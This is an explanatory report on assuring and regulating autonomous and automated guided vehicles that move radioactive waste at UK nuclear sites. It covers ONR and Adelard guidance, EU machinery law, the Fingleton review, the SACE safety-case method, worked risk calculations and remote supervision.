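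The AI would be deployed in phases. One workshop suggestion was that it should first learn from an operator, then work under an operator's supervision, and only then work autonomously within limits set by conventional systems. At each new phase, the licensee should assume the existing training data is inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Testing at the supplier's factory may also be insufficient, because lighting and temperature on site can change how the AI performs.

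The participants thought, however, that a robot's record in industry might support a modest reliability claim. An AGV that has worked in hundreds of warehouses could have such a record, although not for nuclear loads. SafeMove has no comparable record yet.

These findings came from discussions, not robot tests, and the two regulators state that they are not formal positions. But the advice to assume failure is probably the best available guide to what a UK inspector would ask about a planner, and it is consistent with everything the regulator has published since.

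### The second exercise, and a detector that finds four items in five

A second exercise ran from September 2025 to March 2026, with Sellafield Ltd among the partners. ONR reports that it found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses of AI would be incompatible with the existing rules. This is weak evidence about driverless vehicles, because the cases were weld inspection and waste characterisation, and the models analysed images without moving anything. Each model did one task and stopped learning once trained.

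The most relevant case is sorting intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. A model identifies particular items in camera images, a job that people do now, and a separate gamma detector that uses no AI checks how radioactive those items are. The model's detection performance is only about 80 per cent. The existing manual process also uses gamma checks and sends nothing to the wrong place. The aim is to work faster while keeping that record.

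A mediocre AI component can therefore be part of an acceptable system if something independent checks it. As ONR describes it, the gamma detector verifies the items that the model has picked out, so it would catch an item picked out by mistake. But if the 80 per cent figure means that the model misses one item in five, something else has to find the missed items. Similarly, on a vehicle, a second program that only re-examines the people a camera has detected cannot help someone the camera missed, whereas a safety scanner monitors the whole protective field independently of the camera.

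The target in the weld case is a 90 per cent chance of finding a serious defect, with 95 per cent confidence. A model could meet it by finding 29 test defects in a row. This is the current industry standard for weld inspection, where other safeguards limit the harm from a missed defect, but it would be far too low for a vehicle's only means of detecting people.

The 2026 exercise changed some of the advice. ONR is now less strict than Adelard about updates. It says that not every change to an AI system requires complete revalidation, and it wants a proportionate way to decide how much of the validation to repeat. It also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing some of them as evidence accumulates. For example, a site might close a road for every transfer in the first year and later allow other vehicles on part of it during transfers. The designers would have to plan for this from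 the beginning, because relaxing a rule is useful only if the vehicle and the building can work under both the strict and the relaxed versions.

A licensee can buy a planner from a contractor, but it remains legally accountable for safety and needs enough expertise to judge what it has bought. ONR warns that intellectual property could make it harder to get evidence from suppliers. This could be an obstacle at Sellafield, where developers in the transport project keep the rights to their work. The licensee would be wise to agree access to the training data, test failures and change records before it chooses a planner.

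### Why the planner's authority matters

Adelard's research for ONR, finished in March 2026, reached a more cautious conclusion. According to ONR's summary, researchers have so far been unable to find suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The research also found that AI could work in a wide range of nuclear applications if combined with other technology. ONR says it is starting to see signs that good system design could make an adequate safety demonstration possible in some cases.

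Adelard divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy: giving information, giving advice, limited control, and full autonomy. A vehicle that plans its own route from sensor data belongs to the last level. Adelard expects fully autonomous systems to be used only where they have no safety significance, or where outside constraints, such as an enclosed space, keep every possible action safe.

A site can move its vehicle to a lower level by giving the same software less authority. A planner that suggests a route for a person to approve is giving advice. A planner that can choose between two routes engineers have already approved, while interlocks block everything else, probably has only limited control. An AGV that follows a line on the floor may contain no AI, and if so, most of this research does not apply to it.

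For automation that spares people a radiation dose, Adelard compares the hazard of the original task with the hazards of failure and recovery. If recovery is far more dangerous than the task, the site would probably need more confidence in the AI than anyone can provide. If failures are harmless and recovery is no worse than doing the task without AI, the risk may be ALARP. In the earlier examples, a closed flask on an open road could pass this test, but an unshielded box in a shield door would almost certainly fail unless machines could recover the box.

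Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends working up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. It also proposes introducing AI in the order shown below. The transport examples are illustrative, and a full hazard analysis could change the position of any of them in that order.

| Type of AI system | Possible transport example |
|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Software that predicts when a transporter needs maintenance |
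| Some safety risk, which the surrounding system can limit | A planner choosing between approved routes in a locked store, with a scanner and interlocks |
| Some safety risk that is hard to limit, but with tolerable consequences | A planner moving a closed flask at walking pace on a quiet road, where it can stop safely |
| Safety-critical, justified by a larger benefit | A planner moving unshielded boxes through shield doors |

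The risk also depends on whether anyone would notice a failure. Adelard rates an undetectable failure with a minor effect on safety functions as medium risk, the same as a detectable failure with a significant effect. Staff would notice a vehicle that stopped in the road, but they might not discover for months that one had left a package in the wrong bay and reported a successful delivery.

Adelard suggests a slow timetable and thinks the industry is still early in the first of three phases. Regulators would accept the first AI systems for low-integrity uses in the second phase, one to five years away, and more critical systems in the third, three to ten years away. Counting from March 2026, the second phase runs from 2027 to 2031 and the third from 2029 to 2036. Sellafield hoped to have fully automated transfers by late 2028, which looks more realistic for a vehicle on a fixed route than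 for one that replans its route. AI research is moving quickly, though, and Adelard accepts that today's hard problems may become easier.

### The joint principles and the American rules

The UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024. According to ONR, they cover existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's lifetime, and documentation of the safety argument. They are high-level and set no limit on how often a vehicle may fail to detect a pedestrian.

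The joint paper also has a four-quadrant chart that sorts AI by how autonomous it is and how serious its failure would be. ONR wanted its 2026 exercise to help move the industry from the corner where both are low towards the middle. An autonomous vehicle carrying an unshielded box would be in the opposite corner, so the regulators' practical work has not yet reached the most difficult kind of driverless transport.

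The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published advice on deploying AI in the nuclear power industry, covering a system's data, its interface with people and how to manage it over its lifetime. ONR described this as a broad introduction. In April 2026 the IAEA was still preparing a more specific document on safety and security. Licensees can use such publications to find good practice, but not as a licence for a vehicle.

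In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial plants, while the Energy Department oversees nuclear safety at most of its own sites. Their main safety rules apply to a hazard whether a driver or planning software causes it. At commercial fuel facilities, Part 70 of the NRC's regulations has long required operators to make an accident "highly unlikely" if it could give a worker a dose of 1 sievert, and "unlikely" if it could give 0.25 sieverts. Someone trapped one metre from the unshielded box in the earlier example, at 100 mSv (0.1 sieverts) an hour, would receive 0.25 sieverts in two and a half hours and 1 sievert in ten.

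Part 830, the Energy Department's nuclear safety rule, requires contractors to have an approved safety analysis for a facility that could cause significant harm, and to check whether a proposed change goes beyond that analysis. Replacing a driver with planning software would almost certainly require this check. So would using an AGV on the same route, but the analysis should be much shorter because the AGV's behaviour is limited.

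American requirements may be changing faster than British ones. An executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. If the commission goes ahead with its plan to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, an American plant will have less legal reason to spend money on reducing a driver's small dose, though it will still have to prevent the vehicle from causing an accident.

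### The supervisor in EU machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, which an official correction changed. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, largely about digital documents, so a buyer should check the current text before signing a contract.

In the Regulation, "autonomous" covers mobile machinery with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. Many AGVs would therefore count as autonomous under EU law, even if they only follow preset routes.

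The manufacturer can use either or both of two methods to protect people from an autonomous machine's movements. The machine can work in an area enclosed by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect people and obstacles nearby. The first method suits a locked waste store, while a shared road needs the second, which comes with limits on speed and stopping distance.

The machine also needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and warns them of dangerous situations that need their attention. The Regulation describes this surveillance as non-permanent, so the supervisor could do other work until an alert arrives. In nuclear transport terms, this could allow unattended operation, as long as somebody is responsible for responding to alerts.

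The supervisor's powers are limited to stopping or starting the machine remotely and sending it to a safe position. They can use these powers only when they can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. A waste vehicle therefore needs camera coverage wherever it might have to be restarted remotely, including inside a shield doorway. A recovery crew might also want to drive the vehicle remotely with its scanner overridden, but this would probably have to be a separate mode with its own safeguards.

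The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. The National Nuclear Laboratory specified that its AGV should stop when the radio link fails, which fits this rule well. Letting a vehicle continue slowly to the next hold point after losing contact fits less well, so a manufacturer who wanted that behaviour would have to explain how it complied or provide a second link that kept the supervisor informed.

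The Regulation has stricter procedures for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body has to assess these functions before the machine goes on sale. Whether a locked model counts as self-evolving is open to argument. A manufacturer can largely avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the protective layer, which is also the better engineering choice for now.

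Fitting an old transporter with a self-driving kit is the cheapest route to a driverless vehicle, but the site may take on a manufacturer's duties and a lot of paperwork. This happens if the change, whether physical or digital, is a substantial modification, which broadly means one that the original maker did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to need new protection.

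The Regulation excludes machinery for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety, though this exception is probably narrow. It also does not apply directly in Great Britain. But a supplier that sells across Europe is likely to use a single design that complies, so a British site may get the supervisory function anyway.

### Is nuclear regulation too cautious?

These requirements may seem excessive for a slow vehicle carrying a very strong container. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the UK government, argued that nuclear regulation had become too complex and risk-averse. On AI and autonomous robotics, it found that the sector had been slow and sometimes "actively resistant".

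Part of the problem, on this account, is that when one plant adopts an expensive safety measure, the measure becomes good practice and every other operator feels obliged to copy it. This could easily happen with driverless vehicles. If the first site bought a dedicated rescue vehicle for unshielded boxes, the operator of a later site might feel obliged to buy one for closed flasks that do not need it.

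Fingleton reports that a change of regulator during asbestos removal at Winfrith in Dorset led to a 12-month delay and about £8.5 million in extra costs, without changing how anyone did the work. In another of Fingleton's examples, the developer added expensive air filters during the assessment of a Japanese reactor design, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Both cases are hard to defend, but Fingleton chose them to support an argument, so they do not show how often regulation is excessive.

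The review recommended that risks at or below a "broadly acceptable" level should normally count as ALARP. It considers ONR's existing benchmark for radiation workers in normal operation, 1 mSv a year, too strict. Most British radiation workers already average less than that, so the change would remove much of the legal pressure to reduce drivers' doses further. The reform is meant to encourage new technology, but it could weaken one of the reasons for buying a driverless vehicle.

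Fingleton also wanted to replace the "gross disproportion" test in ALARP. For the highest tolerable risks, people have in practice taken "gross" to mean a cost of up to ten times what the risk reduction is worth. The new test would be whether a measure is proportionate, given the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost, and any useful activity it might prevent.

A hypothetical vehicle that saves 10 person-mSv a year would prevent 0.015 deaths over 30 years, using the review's figure of a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert. If a prevented death is valued at £2 million, that saving is worth £30,000, or £300,000 with a factor of ten. Sellafield's programme spent more than that on two proof-of-concept contracts. A site would not have to buy the vehicle for its dose saving under either test.

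The second example is a better scanner that reduces the chance of a fatal collision from one in 4,000 years to one in 40,000. Over 30 years, that reduction would be worth £13,500, or £135,000 with a factor of ten. If the scanner cost £50,000, the old test could require it, but a simple comparison of costs and benefits would not. The reform would therefore mainly affect moderately expensive protection for people near the vehicle, and this effect deserves the most scrutiny.

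The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technology and AI. Accepting them does not itself change the law, so a licensee must apply whichever test is in force when it writes its safety case.

Fingleton says the review is not meant to weaken safety, and expects simpler rules to improve it. Defenders of the present system reply that inspectors use ONR's dose benchmarks only to decide when to stop asking companies to do more. According to the review, both companies and inspectors treat the benchmarks as targets anyway. ONR concluded in May 2026 that the UK's outcome-focused framework is well suited to AI. ONR was judging its own system, but the framework is flexible in that nothing in it requires a driver in the cab.

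Some of the caution comes from the companies. One licensee told the review that it had avoided modular manufacturing partly because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. Similarly, ONR reports that its 2026 exercise explored more ambitious uses of AI than the industry had originally proposed.

The review is probably right about unnecessary paperwork and rising standards. But a more generous legal definition of ALARP would not fill the main gap in the evidence for autonomous vehicles, which is that nobody can yet show that a planner is reliable enough to protect people by itself. AGVs with a conventional protective layer need much less evidence, so excessive demands would be harder to justify for these vehicles.

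A licensee can also challenge those demands. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection. A site planning its first driverless transfers could raise similar questions before it writes the specification, such as whether a closed flask moving at walking pace needs a rescue vehicle.

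## How is a safety case built for a vehicle that makes its own decisions?

A licensee builds most of the safety case without relying on the vehicle to make correct decisions. Engineers identify where a wrong decision could cause harm, then show that something simpler than the vehicle's planning software would prevent that harm. The published nuclear examples mostly follow this approach, but they concern hypothetical or unfinished robots, none of which moves waste packages around a site.

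### Claims that rest on simple equipment

The top claim in a safety case is usually too broad to prove directly, so it is split into smaller claims until each can rest on evidence. In 2018 ONR illustrated this with a simplified case for a crane that retrieves waste from an old silo. Hydrogen can build up in the waste and escape suddenly, and if it ignited it could breach the containment. The top claim was that this risk is ALARP. It was supported by claims that there are enough independent barriers, that each is as reliable as the hazard requires, and that the evidence for each is good enough.

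UK nuclear sites sort safety equipment into classes by its importance, and each class has an expected range of reliability.

| Barrier in the silo | Class | Expected failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural ventilation | 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Argon in the silo | 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Software that limits how deep the grab can dig | 3 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |

The safety case relies most on the ventilation, because almost nothing in it can go wrong, and least on the software, because it is the most complex barrier. ONR still expected a clear trail from the software's specification to its tests, as well as further tests and code analysis by independent people. A planner is far more complex than a depth limit, so by this reasoning a safety case should rely on it even less.

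### York's method, stage by stage

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method for adding the parts of a safety case that autonomy makes necessary. Engineers work through its eight stages alongside their ordinary safety analysis, which still has to cover brakes, batteries and lifting gear. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, likewise argue that autonomy requires additions to existing safety processes but does not overturn them.

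A site might want an autonomous vehicle to carry waste packages from a loading bay to the storage bays of a locked store. Engineers first set out the operating context by stating which decisions the vehicle makes for itself, defining its operating domain and listing the situations it will meet there. An office robot's domain might include "walls", but a lidar can miss a wall made of translucent material, so the engineers have to specify the material too. In a waste store, they might need to specify polished steel, wet floors and packages that stick out of their bays. But if they add too much detail, they will have more combinations than anyone can analyse.

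Hazards are identified by comparing the real situation at each decision with what the vehicle's software has recorded. The next table shows this comparison for a vehicle approaching a shield door.

| Real door | Door in the software | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Drive on | Collision |
| Closed | Closed | Wait | Safe |
| Closed | Open | Drive on | Collision |
| Open | Closed | Wait | Delay, and a blocked route |
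| Open | Open | Drive on | Safe, if the doorway is clear |

The vehicle may hit the closed door because its software has wrongly recorded the door as open, or because its planner keeps it moving despite a correct record. Under SACE, these are two possible causes of the same hazardous scenario, in which the vehicle approaches a closed door and does not stop. An interlock that reads the door's position directly would prevent both collisions, while a better camera would help only with the wrong record.

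The safe operating concept turns these hazards into rules for the whole vehicle. One rule might require the vehicle to stop before a marked line unless the door is fully open. The rules describe behaviour observable from outside the vehicle, so engineers can choose the sensors and brakes later. Engineers can also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. If the long-range scanner fails, for example, the vehicle might continue at 0.3 m/s using a short-range one.

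SACE does not define how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already decided this, and they note that a UK consultation on driverless cars found no majority support for any of three proposed standards. A nuclear site is better placed to answer this because its regulator publishes numerical targets.

Engineers then divide each rule among the vehicle's parts. For example, a rule about stopping distance becomes a reaction time for the scanner and controller and a deceleration for the brakes. The vehicle could still break the rule even if each part meets its figure, as when the braking figure assumes a dry floor. SACE therefore requires a written explanation of how the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original rule. Engineers use York's separate AMLAS method for any component that learns from data.

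In the design stage, engineers have to justify their choice of backups, fault checks and monitors. A second scanner identical to the first adds little protection, because both could miss the same shiny object. Next, the engineers use prompts such as "erroneous but credible" to look for harm that the design could cause while meeting every requirement. For example, a floor-code reader might pick up a valid code from the next bay, and nothing about the reading would look wrong.

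A separate stage covers what happens outside the operating domain. Sensors are slow and inexact, so the software should apply a tighter limit than the real one. In one of SACE's examples, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. A store vehicle rated for five tonnes might similarly refuse any package over 4.8 tonnes. Engineers must also choose the least risky response for a vehicle already outside its domain. Returning to the domain is often best, but reversing a heavy load over a wet floor could be worse than waiting.

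The last stage is verification, which the July 2026 revision changed more than any other. Engineers must explain in a plan why their tests are sufficient and record in a log what they did. Hawkins and colleagues advise using mathematical proof with caution and only in combination with testing.

SACE covers a single vehicle, so a store with two would need extra analysis of how they could obstruct each other. It also ends when the vehicle goes into service. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws on SACE to help developers judge whether a system that is still a concept is feasible before they invest heavily in it. A project at the stage Sellafield's had reached in 2024 would probably benefit more from that approach than from the full SACE method.

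### What the glovebox team found

Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, applied SACE to a robotic glovebox for the regulators' first sandbox exercise. The two robot arms belonged to an existing test project, but the AI was hypothetical. It would use cameras to recognise a radioactive sample, then cut, clean and package it.

In one hazardous scenario, an arm carrying an object keeps moving towards its support frame, which could breach the glovebox. The team therefore required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached and spreads contamination inside the box.

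The volume of work was the main difficulty. The arms had so many possible activities that the team limited the analysis to four. A small change to either the operating domain or the list of situations could force engineers to rewrite the other. The decision tables also produced many outcomes, so the team rated their severity to separate the dangerous ones from the inconvenient ones. Mulvana and colleagues estimate that an AI safety case roughly doubles the time spent on safety assurance, at least at first.

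They also had no systematic way to show that the list of hazardous scenarios was complete, and they relied on peer review. The 2026 edition of SACE suggests independent review and simulation for this step but gives no measure of completeness.

They say that engineers cannot apply SACE after choosing the hardware, which is awkward for anyone buying a vehicle. Yet their own hardware came with constraints from the outset, and they expect few nuclear robots to be designed without any. A site could still work through SACE's early stages before signing a contract, then reject an unsuitable vehicle or restrict where it may go.

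The paper's most useful finding is probably that fixed, pre-defined behaviour could easily have replaced many of the autonomous decisions. For transport, this often means using an AGV instead of an autonomous vehicle. Two of the paper's six authors helped to write SACE, so it is not an independent test of the method, though it describes the difficulties openly.

The project was about 40 per cent complete in early 2024. The team hoped to produce a template for other nuclear robots and agree with ONR on whether such systems were viable. The regulators' second exercise dealt with other uses of AI, so it did not continue the work on robot arms.

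### A pond robot with whiskers

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent fuel storage pond. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on it. The case covers only collisions, with an assumed dose below 2 mSv, and offers two ways to prevent them.

In the simpler version, flexible whiskers around the robot press switches that cut power to its propellers. The robot cannot steer around obstacles this way, but the mechanism is simple enough for engineers to make a firm claim about its reliability. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use it now.

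In the other version, written rules determine how the robot avoids the obstacle, so it could steer away or reverse instead of just stopping. Either the camera's image classifier or a separate conventional sensor can trigger the rules, and engineers can check every combination of rules mathematically. The method exists, but suitable programming languages and tools did not yet exist when Anderson and Dennis wrote the paper. Neither version depends on the image classifier for safety.

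The whiskers still depend on the ordinary navigation, because if the robot kept bumping into things, the switches would wear out and operators might be tempted to disable them. So even with a very good guard, a site needs some evidence that the planner usually works.

Benjumea and colleagues divide the work differently for their inspection robot. Of 41 requirements, four go to a rule-based safety system:

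- stop when an obstacle is very close
- return to the start when an obstacle is within a set range
- return to the start when the battery is critically low
- leave at once if the radiation is too high

The autonomous system handles the other 37, including the speed limit and an accurate position. This weakens the separation between the two systems. A robot can stop without knowing where it is, but it needs to know its position to return to the start. If the safety system relies on the autonomous system for that position, one error could cause both to fail. The rules can also conflict when an obstacle blocks the way out of a highly radioactive area. On a heavy vehicle, the safety system should enforce the speed limit, and its main response should be to stop.

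*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that the safety case for a nuclear robot limit its safety claims to specific parts of the system, such as the robot's whiskers.

### A worked case for a closed store

Suppose the vehicle in the locked store makes 250 journeys a year and the planner gives a dangerous command on every one, in line with the regulators' advice to assume that the AI fails. Suppose also that the protective layer fails to stop the vehicle on one demand in 1,000, and that one impact in 1,000 breaches the package. These figures are illustrative.

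releases per year = 250 × 1 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00025

That is 2.5 releases in 10,000 years, or one in 4,000 years. The protective layer's reliability is on the border between Class 1 and Class 2, so the site would need much better evidence for it than for ordinary commercial equipment, which is usually Class 3.

ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024) sets out the numerical targets that inspectors use. Each has a basic safety level, which a new facility should at least meet, and a stricter basic safety objective, which reflects modern standards. Neither is a legal limit, and the duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) also applies. The targets for any single accident depend on the dose to someone on the site.

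| Dose | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective | One release in 4,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–20 mSv | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years | Meets both |
| 20–200 mSv | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10,000 years | Meets the level only |
| 200–2,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | Meets the level only |
| Over 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | Meets neither |

The same vehicle could therefore be well within the targets or well outside them, depending on what it carries. The dose to workers would probably be at the lower end with nobody in the store, but the safety case would then rely partly on the locked doors to keep people out.

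ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps these numbers but renames the objective the "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. The draft also recommends using best estimates for these comparisons where practicable. Assuming the planner is wrong on every journey is far from a best estimate, because such a vehicle would stop 250 times a year and the site would soon withdraw it. The assumption makes the comparison stricter than necessary, which is reasonable while nobody can support a better figure.

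The comparison is too generous in another respect, because the draft excludes the risk to people who return for recovery work after an accident. In a closed store, they may be the only people who receive a significant dose, so the site has to assess their risk separately.

### When one fault defeats two barriers

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if failure of the protective layer does not change the chance that an impact breaches the package. A faulty speed sensor could violate this assumption by making the protective field too small when the vehicle is moving fastest.

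| Assumption | Releases in 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Barriers fail independently | 2.5 |
| The protective layer is only as good as the best Class 3 equipment (1 failure in 100) | 25 |
| One layer failure in 100 also allows a speed that always breaches the package | 27 |
| The layer uses the planner's position and misses 1 wrong command in 10 | 250 |
| Both the speed fault and the shared position | 2,700 |

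The speed fault affects only one layer failure in 100, but it makes releases 11 times as frequent. The vehicle would then fail to meet the basic safety level for doses between 200 and 2,000 mSv. With both faults, there would be a release about every four years. A separate speed sensor and an independent position check would improve the site's safety much more than a slightly more reliable scanner.

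The figure of one failure in 1,000 demands also has to cover more than broken parts. Equipment at the bottom of PL d, running day and night, has a dangerous failure about once every 114 years. If the planner were wrong on every journey, each such failure would be discovered through an impact on the next journey, so broken parts would cause an impact about once every 114 years. The worked case allows one every four years. Most of that allowance is for objects the scanner cannot detect, mistakes in its settings and other errors that cannot be found from a parts list.

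### A package that survives the worst impact

The chance of a breach is the hardest figure in the worked case to support with tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one impact in 1,000 breaches a package would take about 3,000 impacts without a breach, which is impractical. The site can avoid needing this figure by using a package that survives the worst impact the vehicle could cause.

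A fall with the same energy gives a rough idea of how bad a collision could be:

height = (total moving mass ÷ package mass) × v² ÷ 2g

Here v is the vehicle's speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. This assumes that the package absorbs all the energy, as it might if the vehicle crushed it against a wall. With a five-tonne package on a ten-tonne vehicle, a collision at 1.2 m/s is equivalent to a fall of 22 centimetres. At 10 mph it is equivalent to about three metres. But if the vehicle can lift the package 1.2 metres off the floor, dropping it from that height would be more than five times as severe as the slower collision. In that case the site should limit the lifting height before addressing the planner.

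If the motors' gearing prevents the vehicle from exceeding the speed assumed in the calculation, the release no longer depends on what the planner commands. ONR's 2026 draft similarly distinguishes, for large releases, between accident sequences that are physically impossible and those that are only extremely unlikely. Engineers would still have to consider sharp corners, fires and other packages falling from a stack.

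The evidence now has to show that every package is as strong as its design. If one in 1,000 had a badly fastened lid that opened in any collision, there would again be 2.5 releases in 10,000 years. Without the protective layer, there would be one release every four years. Such mistakes do happen. In 2019, a container at Sellafield left its station unwelded. A strong package therefore greatly reduces the need to trust the planner, but it makes the release check more important and does not justify removing the scanner. It also does not protect a person in the vehicle's path.

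### Would another way of moving the packages be safer?

An ALARP argument has to compare the vehicle with the alternatives. Anderson and Dennis assume this comparison has already shown that an autonomous robot is necessary, but a licensee would have to carry it out. The following table uses the same 250 journeys as the earlier example, at 20 minutes each, and the same dose of 0.02 mSv per journey to each of two workers.

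| Option | Driving dose (person-mSv a year) | Driving time (hours a year) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven truck | 10 | 83 | People are beside the load on every journey |
| Remotely driven truck | 0 | 83 | The driver depends on cameras and a radio link |
| Fixed conveyor | 0 | 0 | A jam has to be cleared inside the store |
| Autonomous vehicle | 0 | 0 | The case cannot rely on the planner |

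If the same two people made every journey with the driven truck, each would receive five times ONR's dose objective for radiation workers, which is a good reason to move them out of the store. Remote driving would reduce their dose as much as autonomy would. The autonomous vehicle would save only 83 more hours of driving a year, or about two working weeks. At nine packages a day, the rate Sellafield's new store can handle, it would save about 750 hours a year.

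A remote driver who gave a dangerous command on one journey in 100 would cause 2.5 releases in a million years, one hundredth of the number in the worked case. The numbers differ mostly because the worked case gives the planner no credit, so this isn't evidence that people drive better. Under that assumption, an autonomous vehicle needs a stronger protective layer or package to make an equally good safety case.

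The conveyor removes the choice of route, which fits ONR's preference for eliminating a hazard over controlling it. In a new store it could well be the best option, along with an AGV on a fixed route. In a store that already holds waste, however, the installers would be exposed to radiation. If the work took 500 hours at 0.05 mSv an hour, they would receive 25 person-mSv, as much as from two and a half years of driving. The conveyor's motors and rollers would also need maintenance inside the store.

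An autonomous vehicle is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds for a closed store with one journey a day. It makes more sense where journeys are frequent and routes change often, which is more likely on site roads than in a store. Anderson and Dennis allow a site to argue that a prototype's long-term benefits outweigh its immediate disadvantages. That argument could be legitimate for a trial, but a site should not keep using it once the vehicle is in routine service.

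### Cases that confirm what their authors want

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had reached hot pipework, a danger that came partly from the original design and partly from later modifications. The aircraft's safety cases had failed to identify and remedy the hazard. ONR lists excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the shortcomings that the official review exposed.

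*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports similar criticisms of safety cases in general, including confirmation bias, poor guidance on building arguments and a poor record of expressing uncertainty. The format itself encourages confirmation bias. SACE's template starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe and leaves blanks for the supporting details, so a team under pressure to deliver a vehicle could fill in every blank without seriously looking for evidence against the claim. A language model could fill in the same template in minutes, and ONR's 2026 draft allows companies to use AI to help write safety cases if they oversee it properly and disclose any substantial influence it had.

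The usual remedy is independent review. For high-risk systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the design reviewers may need to come from a different organisation. But independence helps little if the reviewers see only the evidence selected by the people who wrote the safety case. The site could instead ask the reviewers to argue the opposite claim, that the vehicle will breach a package within five years, and give them time with the vehicle to look for ways this could happen.

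The people who write a safety case can also record their doubts. At marked points in a SACE argument, they have to explain why a particular item, such as the list of hazards, can be trusted. ONR's draft says a safety case should identify its weaknesses and any optimism in it. In the worked case, the first doubt listed should be that no test supports the figure for breached packages. Each doubt needs someone responsible for it and a test that could settle it, or the list may go unread.

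Monitoring in service can reveal mistakes that everyone missed beforehand. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes moving some safety assurance from development into operation and updating the safety case as evidence arrives, and demonstrates the approach on an underwater vehicle. In its draft, ONR also expects companies to update their cases after incidents and test results. SACE leaves this work to the operator.

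A store could check the claim that the protective layer fails once in 1,000 demands by recording every time the layer has to act. If the layer acted 20 times in the first year and failed once, either the site was very unlucky or the claim was wrong, because a layer that good would have a 2 per cent chance of failing in 20 demands. Twenty successful stops would be weak evidence for the claim, because a layer that failed once in 50 demands would have a 67 per cent chance of the same result. The site should therefore decide before the first transfer which results would make it stop using the vehicle.

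## Who supervises the vehicle, and when can that person be withdrawn?

The licensee has to appoint a qualified person to supervise every transfer, but that person can work from a control room if automatic equipment handles anything that needs a fast response. Moving people away from the vehicle reduces their radiation dose. Then withdrawing the supervisor from the control room doesn't reduce dose any further, and at 250 twenty-minute journeys a year it saves only about 83 hours of supervision. A site with one vehicle therefore has little to gain from that second step, which also needs the most evidence.

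### What a driver does besides steering

A driver may hear a bearing start to grind, smell a hot brake or see a colleague waving from a side road. The next table shows how the duty to notice such signs, among others, could be reassigned. The allocation is illustrative, and a site would need to check it by watching its own drivers at work.

| Driver's duty | Automatic equipment | Remote supervisor | What the site loses |
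|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for people | Safety scanner and brakes | Can press stop, usually too late | Eye contact with pedestrians |
| Noticing odd sounds, smells and vibration | Microphones, heat and vibration sensors | Interprets the alarms | Any sign that no sensor measures |
| Spotting leaks | Cameras, fluid and radiation detectors | Checks the pictures | A close look during the journey |
| Judging unusual situations | Little, beyond stopping | Decides whether to wait, reroute or call someone | Speed, and a view of the whole scene |
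| Guarding the load | Locks and tamper alarms | Calls the police | One more person near the load |
| Witnessing the movement | Cameras and recordings | Confirms that the package stayed aboard | An eyewitness |
| Responding first to a breakdown or fire | Brakes, perhaps fire suppression | Raises the alarm | Someone already on the spot |

Some of these losses are smaller than they look, because a driver in a cab can't see a drip under the flask either. Staff can inspect the vehicle at both ends of the journey. But if the vehicle travels at walking pace for 20 minutes, a leak that begins at departure could leave a trail along about 1.4 km of road before anyone looks.

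The law also gives people duties that a planner cannot take over. ONR's *LC 26* (2025) explains a licence condition that requires suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed by the licensee, to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. "Operations" includes the carriage of radioactive material and waste, so the condition covers a driverless transfer. The appointed people must also tell the licensee about any sign that an operation may be unsafe. Where appropriate, the licensee must appoint "duly authorised persons" for this work under a separate condition.

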